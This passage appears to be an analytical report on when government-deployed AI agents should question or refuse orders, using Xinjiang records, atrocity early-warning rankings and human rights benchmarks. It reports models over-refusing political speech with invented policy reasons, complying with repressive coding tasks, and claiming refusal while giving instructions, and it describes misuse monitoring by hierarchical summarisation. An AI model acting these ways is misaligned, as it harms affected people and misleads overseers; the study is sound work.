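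Anthropic's constitution has a similar exercise, in which Claude imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message and chooses its response as a policy for all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. By the formula, refusing is right if helping that user is about a million times as bad as refusing one of the others, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill a city's population.

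The formula is too demanding for ordinary government work. Helping with mass murder is surely more than 99 times as bad as delaying a database merge, so an agent that starts with a 1% probability that the merge is part of mass murder should refuse before seeing any evidence. The ministry could not use such an agent.

Part of the answer is that $C_C$ should measure only the harm the task adds. Sorting a list of addresses adds little if a clerk could do it in an hour. But a developer should apply this discount cautiously because every copy of the model follows the same policy, and copies that each treat their own part as too small to matter will together carry out the whole crime.

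Wrongful refusals also accumulate. Suppose the agent receives 100,000 tasks a year, of which 1,000 contribute to persecution, and a warning sign appears in 30% of those and in 10% of the lawful ones. If it refused every task with the sign, it would refuse 300 harmful tasks and 9,900 lawful ones, or 33 lawful tasks for every harmful one. It would still carry out the other 700 harmful tasks.

The lawful tasks might include a ration delivery or a search for a missing child. Minorities could lose the most from refusals, because a programme meant to help them is likely to record language, religion or ethnicity. In Xinjiang, officials also used data from the police platform to vet applicants for poverty relief, so an agent that refused everything connected with the platform might have delayed the relief as well. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically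 safe. It also tells Claude that it need not be the last line of defence, because Anthropic and its customers can have other safeguards, though this is less reassuring when the customer is the ministry under suspicion.

The agent can avoid many of these mistakes by asking a question before it decides. Suppose asking does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful refusal does 10 and wrongful compliance does 1,000. If the agent couldn't ask, it should refuse once the probability that the work is part of a crime reaches just under 1%. If it could ask and the answer always settled the matter, it should ask whenever that probability was between 0.1% and 90%, and refuse without asking only above 90%. Real answers are less reliable, so the range is narrower in practice, but a small chance of a very grave crime is usually a better reason to ask than to refuse.

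### Asking officials who may lie

An agent given one piece of the work can ask about its purpose, recipients and legal basis, just as it would for a whole order. Officials in Xinjiang would have struggled to supply a legal basis. Human Rights Watch found no Chinese law that limited stays abroad or made it a crime to use WhatsApp, and the police could legally search a phone only while investigating a specific case.

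But officials can lie, so the agent learns more from a bad answer than from a good one. Suppose 90% of officials with a lawful task give a specific and plausible answer, and 60% of those with something to hide manage to invent one. A plausible answer then lowers the probability that the task is unlawful from 3% to only 2%, while a vague answer or none raises it to about 11%.

If the agent keeps a record of what it is told, the record can help expose a lie. If the ministry says it is renewing passports and later wants the addresses sorted by police district, another copy of the agent or an auditor can notice the contradiction. Anthropic's constitution says that someone who gives false context to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the harm, which is fair to the model and its developer but does not help the people on the list.

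An agent that questioned every task would be very hard to work with, and Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unnecessary questions. An agent therefore needs a reason to ask, and the data is often the best place to look for one.

### Signs in the data

A second leaked spreadsheet, from Qaraqash county, contains 667 entries on 311 detainees. *Ideological Transformation* (Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski, 2020) describes it column by column. The table uses that description to show what an agent could look for.

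| Sign | In the Qaraqash spreadsheet | A lawful reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Religion or ethnicity | The ethnic group and religious circle of people connected to a detainee | Checking that a service reaches minorities |
| Family links | Relatives' names, identity numbers and behaviour | Paying child benefit |
| Detention outcomes | A verdict on whether to keep or release the person | Running a prison |
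| Lawful behaviour as grounds for detention | Praying regularly, applying for a passport | Investigating wrongful detentions |

Each of the first three signs is common in ordinary government records, but the combination is alarming. A prison database should record a charge or a court. The Qaraqash spreadsheet records no judicial process, and its compilers assessed relatives' behaviour when deciding whether to release someone. An agent asked to update the verdicts would have enough information to refuse without knowing anything else about Xinjiang.

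An agent that received only one column might have no such warning. The most common reason for detention in the spreadsheet, listed for 115 people, was breaking the family-planning rules. Without the other columns, a count of each person's children would look like health statistics.

Signs in the data also depend on officials being candid. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably with links to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would have compared transport bookings with police records. OpenAI banned the account, but could not confirm whether any government body had used such a tool. The word "Uyghur" in the title revealed the purpose, and without it the proposal might have passed for ordinary border security.

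### Putting the pieces together

A developer can also look at everything one customer does. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The person might be testing the site or defrauding advertisers with thousands of false clicks, and one click looks the same in both cases. Anthropic therefore has a model summarize each interaction and then summarize the summaries, usually for one user at a time. The model rates the possible harm, and staff check the cases that look worst.

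Anthropic's own reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of individual interactions accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the overall summaries is harder to measure. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse they had found was a small amount of advertising spam, so their results do not show whether the method would recognize persecution in a ministry's files.

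The method would work best on the five face-matching tasks if they all came from one account in the same week. It would miss them if the ministry used several suppliers or ran a model on its own computers. Commenters on the OpenAI researcher's post added that a developer may have agreed to keep no data, and that mass surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis unless the tasks are viewed together. The researcher replied that safeguards do not have to be perfect, because anyone conducting mass surveillance has to evade them on a large scale. If a check has a 1% chance of catching each task, it will almost certainly catch at least one task out of a thousand. But this calculation also assumes that the chances are independent, and a disguise that works once will probably work again.

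If the agent refers a task to a human, that person needs to see more than the agent did and be free to refuse. Officials in Xinjiang evaluated the people the platform flagged, but the app scored the officials on their performance, and the authorities detained officials they thought disloyal. One official told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues had nevertheless come to mark few people as suspicious. If the system lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The official was unsure whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness, but an agent that processed the alerts without knowing about the camps would have had neither reason to be lenient.

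### Surveillance and false alarms

Reviewing a government's account is itself a form of surveillance. To find out whether a ministry is building files on its citizens, the developer has to read those files, and it may keep summaries of them on servers abroad. Sumers and colleagues restrict access to the summaries as strictly as access to the original text, and they recognize that human review of unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns. A democratic government could still reasonably refuse to let a foreign company read its police work.

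A less intrusive system would record only the types of data in each task, the number of people affected and the purpose the ministry gave. A court or data protection authority in the same country could hold this record and compare the tasks. This reviewer would probably be able to connect the five parts of the face-matching order without storing any faces. But this works only if the reviewer is independent. If it isn't, the choice may be between review by a foreign company and no review.

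People could also use false claims of atrocity to make an agent refuse. A rebel group or a hostile state might plant a document in a ministry's files claiming that the buses in an evacuation plan will take people to be killed. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to be less wary of unverified instructions if they ask for more caution, and gives the example of an instruction not to curse. That is sensible when caution does little harm, but refusing to help with an evacuation during a flood could leave people stranded.

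The agent should therefore consider how easily someone could have invented the evidence. Anyone can send an email accusing a ministry of murder, so such an email is very weak evidence. A column of cell numbers in the ministry's own database is much harder for an outsider to plant. Even evidence like that can take a long time to check. Before Human Rights Watch published its analysis of the Aksu spreadsheet, it asked Uyghurs abroad whether they recognized the names, compared identity numbers with an official blacklist and looked up the phone numbers. An agent cannot do all that in the middle of a task. If its only evidence is an email, it should pass the accusation to someone who can investigate and finish the bus timetable, because the water is rising.

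## Atrocity early-warning indicators as refusal criteria

An AI agent asked to schedule buses to move one ethnic group should question the request more in a country where soldiers are already burning villages than in one where politics has been peaceful for decades. Researchers and UN officials have built early-warning systems to identify countries at risk of mass killing, so that governments can act before it starts. A developer could use these systems to help decide when an agent should question an order, and perhaps when it should refuse.

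### A checklist and a ranking

The UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes (2014) is a checklist for human analysts and produces no score. It covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Eight risk factors apply to all three, including armed conflict, a record of serious violations, the capacity to commit atrocities, and preparatory action. Six more each apply to only one crime. For example, signs of intent to destroy a protected group point to genocide, and signs of a plan to attack civilians point to crimes against humanity. Each factor has a list of indicators, and the fourteen for preparatory action include a stronger security apparatus and the marking of people or their property by group.

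The UN framework barely covers the help an AI agent could give. The Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022) points out that the framework's indicators of capacity cover personnel, arms and money but not the ability to track and target victims. It also warns against treating every lawful use of AI surveillance as an atrocity threat, and suggests checking whether institutions have safeguards.

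In 2003 the American political scientist Barbara Harff published a statistical model for forecasting which unstable countries will commit genocide or "politicide", the mass killing of political opponents. The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* lists her key risk factors as authoritarian rule, an elite for whom ethnicity is politically important, an ideology that excludes some groups, and little foreign trade.

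The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has ranked countries every year since 2014. At first it averaged three models, including one based on Harff's work and another that used forecasts of coups and civil wars. In 2017 it replaced all three with a single model.

That model predicts the start of a new "intrastate mass killing". The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines this as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians within a year, by an armed group in the same country, because they belong to a particular group. The killers can be rebels as well as soldiers. The model compares each country today with countries where mass killings began within the next year or two. It uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a country's figures into a probability:

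$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the country's figures, such as its population, and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from past cases. Mass killings are so rare that a model with more than thirty factors could easily fit coincidences in the past cases. The project therefore uses elastic-net regularization, which penalizes large weights and reduces those of the least useful factors to zero.

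In the Early Warning Project's model, the factors associated with a higher risk of mass killing include past mass killings, recent coup attempts, a large population, high infant mortality, restrictions on religious freedom and not having accepted the ICCPR's protocol on individual complaints. The project stresses that these factors are not necessarily causes, so persuading a government to accept the protocol might not prevent any killings.

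### How good the ranking is

The Early Warning Project's latest ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), puts Myanmar, Chad, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso at the top for 2025 and 2026, with Russia 22nd and China 27th. A mass killing is unlikely even in countries near the top. India's estimated risk is 7.5% over the two years, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. Seven governments announced in 2026 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court. Five of them are in the top thirty, so a developer that used the ranking would still watch them after they left.

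The score estimates only the risk of a new mass killing. Myanmar's score, for instance, is the chance that another will begin, by different perpetrators or against a different group, in addition to those already under way. A developer should therefore also check the project's separate list of ongoing mass killings, which are a much stronger reason for suspicion than any forecast.

The Early Warning Project tested its 2020 model by applying it to earlier years. Its *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports that 33 mass killings had begun since 1994, and that in 21 of them (64%) the model had ranked the country among the thirty at highest risk. Given one country-year that preceded a mass killing and one that did not, the model would score the first higher about 85% of the time. This is respectable for a rare event, but the model still produces far more false alarms than correct warnings.

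The project estimates that one or two countries begin a mass killing each year. Suppose there is one a year and the list of thirty includes it two times in three. The chance that any given listed country is hit that year is then:

$$\frac{1 \times \frac{2}{3}}{30} = \frac{1}{45}$$

The other 44 in every 45 are false alarms for that year. If two countries a year begin a mass killing, the figure is still only about one in 22. When the Early Warning Project counts every country with a risk of at least 4% as high-risk, it reports about twenty false positives for each mass killing, even though its forecasts cover two years.

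The list is still informative. It leaves out 138 of the 168 countries. If one mass killing begins each year and a third of them occur in unlisted countries, each unlisted country has an annual risk of about one in 414. A mass killing is therefore about nine times as likely to begin in a listed country as in an unlisted one.

A more accurate model would still raise many false alarms. Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, imagines 150 countries, five of which begin a civil war each year. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the countries that begin a war and 80% of those that don't would flag 33 countries and be right about four of them. At 95% accuracy, which he did not expect to see in his lifetime, it would flag twelve and be right about five. He still thinks such forecasts are worth having, because expert judgement is usually worse and the harm from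 missing a mass killing is immense. His argument supports looking more closely at a flagged country, which takes little enough effort to repeat through many false alarms, but it does not support refusing to work there.

### A score for the country is not a score for the task

Suppose a hospital in Chad asks an agent to schedule its nurses. Chad ranks second for atrocity risk, but the request has nothing to do with killing anyone. Even a government that is committing a mass killing runs hospitals, collects rubbish and pays teachers, and most of this work contributes nothing to the crime.

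Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use atrocity early-warning indicators to decide when an AI system should refuse. The nearest work approaches the subject from other directions. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tests language models on requests that violate the laws of war, while the Sudikoff Interdisciplinary Seminar on Genocide Prevention's *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025) considers how AI could support early warning and how it could spread incitement. But a developer could apply the existing tools in a rule with two parts:

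1. Country indicators set the level of scrutiny. In a high-risk country, the agent asks questions sooner, expects better evidence in reply and sends more tasks to an independent reviewer.
2. Signs in the task decide whether the agent refuses. A high country score is never enough for a refusal, and a low one never excuses helping with a plainly criminal task.

A calculation shows why the two parts fit together. Suppose one task in 10,000 contributes to persecution in an unlisted country and nine in 10,000 do so in a listed one. The first figure is invented. The second assumes that persecution is more common in listed countries by the same factor as mass killing, which the ranking does not show. The table uses the illustrative thresholds from the discussion of single fragments, under which an agent asks about a task if the probability that it contributes to persecution is above 0.1% and refuses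 outright if that probability is above 90%.

| Evidence in the task | Unlisted country | Listed country |
|---|---|---|
| None (a nurses' rota) | 0.01%: do the work | 0.09%: do the work |
| One weak sign, three times likelier if the task contributes to persecution | 0.03%: do the work | 0.27%: ask |
| Several strong signs, together 100,000 times likelier | 91%: refuse | 99%: refuse |

The country matters only in the middle row, where it makes a weak sign enough reason to ask questions. The Qaraqash spreadsheet would fall in the bottom row whichever country it came from.

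### The face-matching order in Chad and the Netherlands

Because the face-matching order names no suspect, the agent would ask what the list is for in both a low-risk and a high-risk state.

The Netherlands is not in the top thirty. If the Dutch ministry replied that it was looking for witnesses to a stabbing and named the police unit that would receive the list, the agent could record the answer and match the faces. (Whether the search is a proportionate interference with privacy is a separate test, which it might well fail.)

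In Chad, the agent would need more than that answer. It would ask for the police report of the stabbing and any court authorization, and send the order to a reviewer outside the ministry before starting. The reviewer would look at what happened after earlier protests. In October 2022, according to the Early Warning Project, Chadian security forces killed more than 100 people and arrested nearly 1,000 in a crackdown on protests. The government also detained hundreds of people who protested the result of the 2024 presidential election. If the reviewer found that officials had used similar lists to jail people without charge, the agent should decline. If the stabbing was real and a judge had approved a search limited to witnesses, the agent could do the work in Chad too.

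Chad's government could complain, correctly, that it has to prove more than the Dutch government does to get the same service. This difference complicates the bias test in which a company gives its model identical orders from two countries. Under the two-part rule, the company should expect the model to ask the two governments different questions but reach the same decision once it has the same evidence. The company should also publish the early-warning list it uses, because otherwise nobody can tell a deliberate difference in scrutiny from a prejudice the model picked up in training.

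### Late data, missed countries and the wrong target

The ranking always lags behind events. The 2024–25 assessment came out in December 2024 but used data from the end of 2023, so it did not reflect Bangladesh's violence against protesters in 2024. The next assessment came out on 15 December 2025 with data for 2024. By then, Tanzania's October election had led to killings. *Conflict Trends* (2026), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, singles them out for their high death toll. The violence may not meet the project's definition of a mass killing, but because Tanzania was not in the top thirty, an agent there would have faced no extra scrutiny.

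Some systems are faster, such as VIEWS, which forecasts deaths in conflict. It more than doubled its projected 2026 death toll for Sudan in a single month, according to PRIO (2025), and it correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024. But because it forecasts conflict deaths, it would be a poor guide to a government that quietly rounds up its critics.

The list of the thirty highest-risk countries missed 12 of the 33 mass killings in the historical test. For three of those, in Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012, the model had too little data to make a forecast. The Early Warning Project warns that its data may not fully reflect conditions where governments keep observers out, as in Xinjiang and North Korea. A developer should therefore treat missing information as a reason for more scrutiny. Otherwise, a government could make its AI agent less cautious by expelling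 journalists.

The project also leaves out killings across borders. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum explains that this was a practical decision, because wars between states have been too rare since 1945 to model well. A government could therefore be planning to massacre civilians in a neighbouring country while its own risk score stayed low.

A more basic problem is that these indicators predict mass killing, while many orders an AI might need to refuse involve other abuses. Belarus, Saudi Arabia and North Korea are not in the top thirty, though all three severely restrict dissent. Moscow officials introduced the Sfera camera system as a way to make metro payments easier. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). Russia is on the current list, but those detentions would not have counted as a mass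 killing in any country. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) may be more useful for orders like these, because it records governments' harmful uses of AI, including biometric surveillance and social scoring. But it collects at most one case of each type per country, so it cannot show whether a government has misused facial recognition once or every day.

### Who keeps the list, and who pays for it

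Governments would have more reason to pressure the project over its ranking if a high rank made AI agents question their ministries. The ranking already has an official use, since the Global Fragility Act of 2019 names it as one source the US president can use when choosing countries for help in preventing violence, but no government is publicly known to have made the project change a country's position. The museum is also an American institution whose governing council consists mostly of presidential appointees, so other states could suspect political bias even if there were none.

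The project publishes its model and data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and detect tampering more easily. A developer could also combine several lists so that no single organization decides how the developer's agents behave. Some suspicion would remain, since more than one list may use the same expert surveys of political freedom.

The extra questions affect many people, because the thirty listed countries hold more than half of humanity, largely because they include India and China. High infant mortality raises a country's score, so agents would often ask the most questions where health services are weakest. If an agent delayed a vaccination register because the register recorded ethnicity, children could fall ill while officials looked for the right document. A developer should therefore let routine health, education and relief work go ahead unless the task itself contains a sign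 of abuse, and should measure how long its agents' questions delay lawful work in listed countries.

### What companies already do in conflict areas

Technology companies have a model for the first part of the rule. The UN Guiding Principles call on businesses to do heightened human rights due diligence in conflict areas, which means examining their effects on the conflict as well as on people's rights. *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies* (Easterday, 2022), a toolkit that Google and Meta helped to fund, recommends that a company list conflict-affected and high-risk areas and sort them into tiers. In a stable, low-intensity conflict, the company might assess one product in depth. In a fragile state where abuses are increasing, its teams would meet monthly and do a rapid assessment. In a volatile war, a crisis team would meet daily and plan how the company could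 leave responsibly.

As in the two-part rule, the company bases its level of scrutiny on the country and its response on what it finds. Easterday's sample policy also accounts for the harm that the "absence" of a product can cause people, so leaving a dangerous country is not automatically the safe choice.

Easterday recommends that product teams flag anything that will be used in a listed area. An AI developer could likewise use the list to set the level of scrutiny for each government customer when signing the contract, and give the agent written instructions to match. This would be more reliable than letting the agent judge a country based on its training data, which could be outdated or prejudiced.

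The developer would then have to keep the setting up to date. In *Respecting Human Rights in Conflict Regions*, Graf and Iff argue that once businesses become involved in a conflict, they face escalating and largely unpredictable human rights risks. An assessment made at the time of sale can therefore soon be wrong. If soldiers seize power in March, the developer should raise the level of scrutiny that week rather than wait for the next ranking in December.

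## How well language models apply human rights norms

A developer can tell an agent how suspicious to be of a particular government, but the agent still has to judge each order it receives. Since 2025, researchers have tested several of the abilities this requires, mostly by asking models questions about rights.

### Opinions on restricting rights

For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues queried eleven models from American, Chinese and French developers between June and October 2025 about governments that restrict rights. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios, six for each of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration. Each article had a minor and a severe restriction, each set in ordinary times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. One minor restriction was three months of compulsory community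 service with a small stipend. In one severe case, security forces held people without charge on the basis of confidential intelligence.

The models wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and GPT-4.1 scored it from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Minor restrictions got higher scores than severe ones. Most models rejected severe restrictions in ordinary times, but were somewhat more accepting if the government cited civil unrest and much more accepting after a natural disaster. They defended the ban on torture and the presumption of innocence most firmly, and accepted restrictions on property, movement and education most readily.

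This roughly follows the law, which bans torture absolutely but lets a state close roads after a flood. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the scores measure how much a model favours restrictions, not whether it would apply the proportionality test correctly. A model that always scored 1 would be wrong about many lawful measures.

The scoring also has weaknesses. GPT-4.1 both wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, so its biases could affect both. When two graduate students scored 100 of the answers, they gave the same score only 56% of the time, though their scores were within one point of each other in 95% of cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43.

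The human baseline was four computer science students who rated 20 scenarios in English. Their average scores ranged from 2.1 to 3.6, so their combined average of 2.86 is a poor guide to what people think, let alone to what the law requires. But the comparison did show that the test format matters. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the students when giving only a number, but nine did when writing a paragraph, mostly by endorsing more restrictions. A developer that tested its model only with multiple-choice questions could miss this difference.

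In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration to four chatbots between November 2025 and February 2026. They judged that 42% of the answers from Grok 4.1 and 36% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash conflicted with the Declaration, compared with 11% for ChatGPT 5.1 and 10% for Fanar 2, a Qatari model. Another 12.5% of Fanar 2's responses were evasive, were refusals or were blocked by its filter. The conflicting answers usually relied on arguments about efficiency, security or science, and seldom rejected a right outright.

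These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the questions were a deliberate stress test. The two researchers who wrote the questions also marked the answers, and some of the marking is legally doubtful. One question was whether police could detain someone who had made credible public death threats but had not been violent. Grok and Gemini answered yes, with judicial oversight. Article 9 prohibits arbitrary arrest and detention, and a credible death threat is a crime in many countries, but Raad and colleagues marked both answers wrong on the ground that Article 9 explicitly prohibits detention for predicted conduct. An agent trained to satisfy this marking might refuse to help police with a lawful arrest.

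Models also marked the answers. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini classed 62% of the borderline answers as conflicting with the Declaration, while Fanar classed 91% as acceptable. Two ministries could therefore give the same doubtful order to agents with the same treaty text and instructions, and get different decisions because they bought different models.

### The language of the order

Samway and colleagues translated their scenarios into seven other languages. The models generally endorsed restrictions least in English and Spanish and most in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the test, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In Zulu, the averages ranged from 1.74 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B. An overlapping team produced a related study, *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). *Testing the authoritarian bias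 of LLMs*, a summary of that study, reports that models approved of authoritarian leaders more when questioned in Mandarin than in English.

Part of the effect that Samway and colleagues found may come from poor translation. They used Google Translate and checked the translations by converting them back into English, which mostly preserved the meaning. But in one published example, the English scenario describes a hurricane that leaves much of the country without electricity, and the Chinese version uses a word for political power instead. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume an agent that questions the face-matching order in English will also question it in Hindi.

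### Instructions from the ministry

A ministry that deploys an agent can usually write the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each task. Samway and colleagues tested two such prompts, one telling the model it was a staunch defender of individual rights and the other a staunch defender of "government authority and social control".

In English, the average score was 3.10 points higher under the second prompt than under the first, on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Google's Gemma 3 27B had one of the lowest scores without a prompt, 2.27, but its score rose to nearly 5.0 under the pro-government prompt, meaning it endorsed almost everything. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same prompt. A developer that tested both models only without a prompt would have thought they were similarly cautious.

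Claude was less resistant to shifting in Romanian and Chinese than in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training may not carry over fully from English to other languages.

The prompts asked for advocacy, so some of the change may be role-play, and the study did not test whether Gemma would carry out the restrictions it praised. Still, a ministry can easily add a sentence about defending public order to a system prompt. If that is enough to change how an agent weighs the protesters' privacy, the ministry can weaken the limit that human rights law places on the agent's obedience without retraining the model.

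### Whose rights, and whose values

Human rights apply equally to everyone, so a model should not defend them more firmly for one nationality than for another. Javed, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked seven models 23 questions about each of 205 national and stateless groups, such as whether its members should have the right to seek asylum. The models were from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 generations, along with a small open model from Mistral. The researchers counted an answer as hedging if it brought in an opposing view instead of simply affirming the right.

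Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups, GPT-4.1 for 10.7%, and the other five models for less than 8%. In four of the seven models, the hedging rate depended significantly on which group the question named. No model hedged about slavery or torture. The rights that models hedged about most included protest and, above all, taking part in elections.

Adding the words "given their history" to a question increased hedging in every model. An interior ministry might get a similar effect by beginning the face-matching order with an account of a minority's past violence, though the study tested opinions, not orders. The problem may be partly fixable. When Javed and colleagues weakened the influence of group identity inside the Mistral model, it affirmed rights more consistently and could still name the capitals of the countries concerned.

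Making models less Western may make their answers less consistent with human rights. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared answers from five older models, including GPT-4 and BLOOM, with the World Values Survey, the Universal Declaration and three regional charters. The models whose answers reflected Western values least were 2% to 4% more likely to produce answers that conflicted with human rights, especially on gender. Some models' answers agreed that "a husband should always know where his wife is".

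This is weak evidence for the claim that human rights belong only to the West, because the difference is small, the study covers five models, and many people outside the West would reject that statement about husbands. But it gives developers a reason to retest a model's treatment of women after training it on more varied cultural material.

Models may also adopt speech restrictions from governments that have no authority over the user. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. Its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% of those about permissive countries, even though the queries came from Australia. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned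 the law against insulting him.

Some models refused to write flyers criticizing Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board found no sign that such a policy existed. It could not tell whether the pattern came from the training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. An agent that refuses a government's order should name the rule it relies on, but its explanation may not be the real cause of the refusal, so the developer needs to check whether the agent applies the rule in similar cases.

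### Reasoning like a human rights lawyer

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes HumRightsBench, which tests a model's legal reasoning rather than its opinions. In one scenario, the fictional state of Hydronia spends its budget on large industrial projects while the water pipes in a poor settlement decay. The model has to identify the kind of failure, choose the treaty article that applies, rank several rules by their authority and relevance, and propose remedies. The researchers recruited people with human rights experience to rate the questions and the realism of the scenarios.

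The researchers ran the pilot in May 2026 on three models from leading companies and one small open model. The table gives the percentage of answers they scored as correct.

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the failure (two questions) | 52 and 68 | 47 and 60 | 54 and 71 | 39 and 52 |
| Choose the rule | 72 | 77 | 77 | 49 |
| Rank the rules | 23 | 18 | 24 | 3 |
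| Propose remedies | 55 | 52 | 63 | 53 |
| Overall | 54 | 51 | 58 | 34 |

The larger models usually found the right article but were much less reliable at identifying what the state had done wrong. An agent with the same weakness might correctly cite Article 17 of the ICCPR, which protects privacy, and still misjudge whether the face-matching order violates it. Qwen 3.5-9B did worst overall, and it is small enough to run on a single high-end processor. A ministry that wanted to keep its data away from foreign companies might well choose a model like it.

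The low ranking scores are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. Thais and colleagues used a very strict standard for a correct ranking, and acknowledge that the task tests the application of law only slightly more than it tests memory. Reviewers also told them that some situations fitted more than one kind of failure. Three of the scenarios had no expert ratings. The remedy scores mean very little, because the two people whose grades set the pass mark agreed barely more often than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.02).

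The pilot also covers only the right to water, which mainly concerns what a state must provide. Limits on obedience depend mostly on what a state must not do, so a model's performance on these questions may not predict whether it would recognize unlawful surveillance.

Human rights law could also be useful in training. *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes an experiment at Google with 100 simulated failures by AI agents. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, reviewed each failure under two sets of criteria. One set was based on the Universal Declaration and human rights principles, and the other, AIR 2024, was based on government policies and companies' safety rules.

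In one case, an agent missed an earlier Japanese description of a surgical suture and wrongly told its user that the design could be patented. Both reviews caught the mistake. The AIR review treated it as a liability problem and recommended disclaimers and a patent attorney. The human rights review pointed out that a patent could keep patients from affordable treatment, and recommended considering licences for poorer countries.

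The human rights criteria drew attention to people outside the conversation, like the protesters in the face-matching order. They also required the reviewer to give more weight to harm that is hard to reverse or that falls on disadvantaged people. But the advice about licences does not correct the agent's faulty search, and a user who only wanted to know whether the suture was new might find it irrelevant. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It compared the feedback that the two sets of criteria produced, and did not show that an agent trained on either would behave better.

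### Noticing during the work

The test closest to government work covers authoritarian requests in general and does not apply human rights law. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the Stanford political economist Hall, gave five models 138 scenarios in March 2026. Some requests stated their purpose openly, some used euphemisms, and the hardest asked for a routine change to a program whose code showed that it served repression.

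Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. GPT-5.4, for example, refused to build a facial recognition system to disrupt protests and identify their organizers. But all five models almost always complied when asked to change existing code. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking what the database was for. In a rare exception, Opus 4.6 declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and targeting them for disruption.

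These models had evidence of the crime in the files they were editing, unlike an agent that sees only one fragment of a crime and may lack the evidence to recognize it. They either missed the evidence or did not treat it as a reason to stop. Models have also stated a concern and then finished the task, as Opus 4.6 did in another of Hall's scenarios, so a developer may have to train models to stop separately from training them to raise concerns. Hall used other language models as judges and had not yet checked their scores against human ratings.

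Direct requests can also succeed when they sound technical. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested the public versions of ChatGPT available between March and May 2026 and got substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. Some of these could have been ordinary engineering requests, such as building facial recognition for several cameras, which may explain why the result looks so much worse than GPT-5.4's on Hall's direct requests. ChatGPT sometimes said it was refusing and then gave detailed instructions, so an auditor who counted only statements of refusal would overestimate its caution.

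None of these tests shows whether an agent doing real work for a state client would notice and refuse an unlawful order. In most of them, the model only answered questions and could not inspect case files or consult an official. Hall's coding tasks are more realistic, but their repressive purpose was deliberately easy to see, and the models worked without a ministry's system prompt.

Hall's test also counts resistance as success, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. According to *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, a later version covers twenty models, and Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of the requests. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how often the model would refuse legitimate requests, such as helping to find a missing child.

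A better test would put an agent in a simulated ministry with an identity register, protest footage and an official who answers questions. The agent would receive many versions of the face-matching order, in several languages and under different system prompts. In some, a judge would have approved a search for witnesses to a stabbing. In others, the files would show that police had jailed people from earlier lists without charge. Human rights lawyers would decide beforehand which orders the agent should carry out, and the developer would count both the orders it wrongly carried out and those it wrongly declined. If the lawyers disagreed about an order, the test could accept a request for more information as the correct response.

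## What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company under conflicting orders

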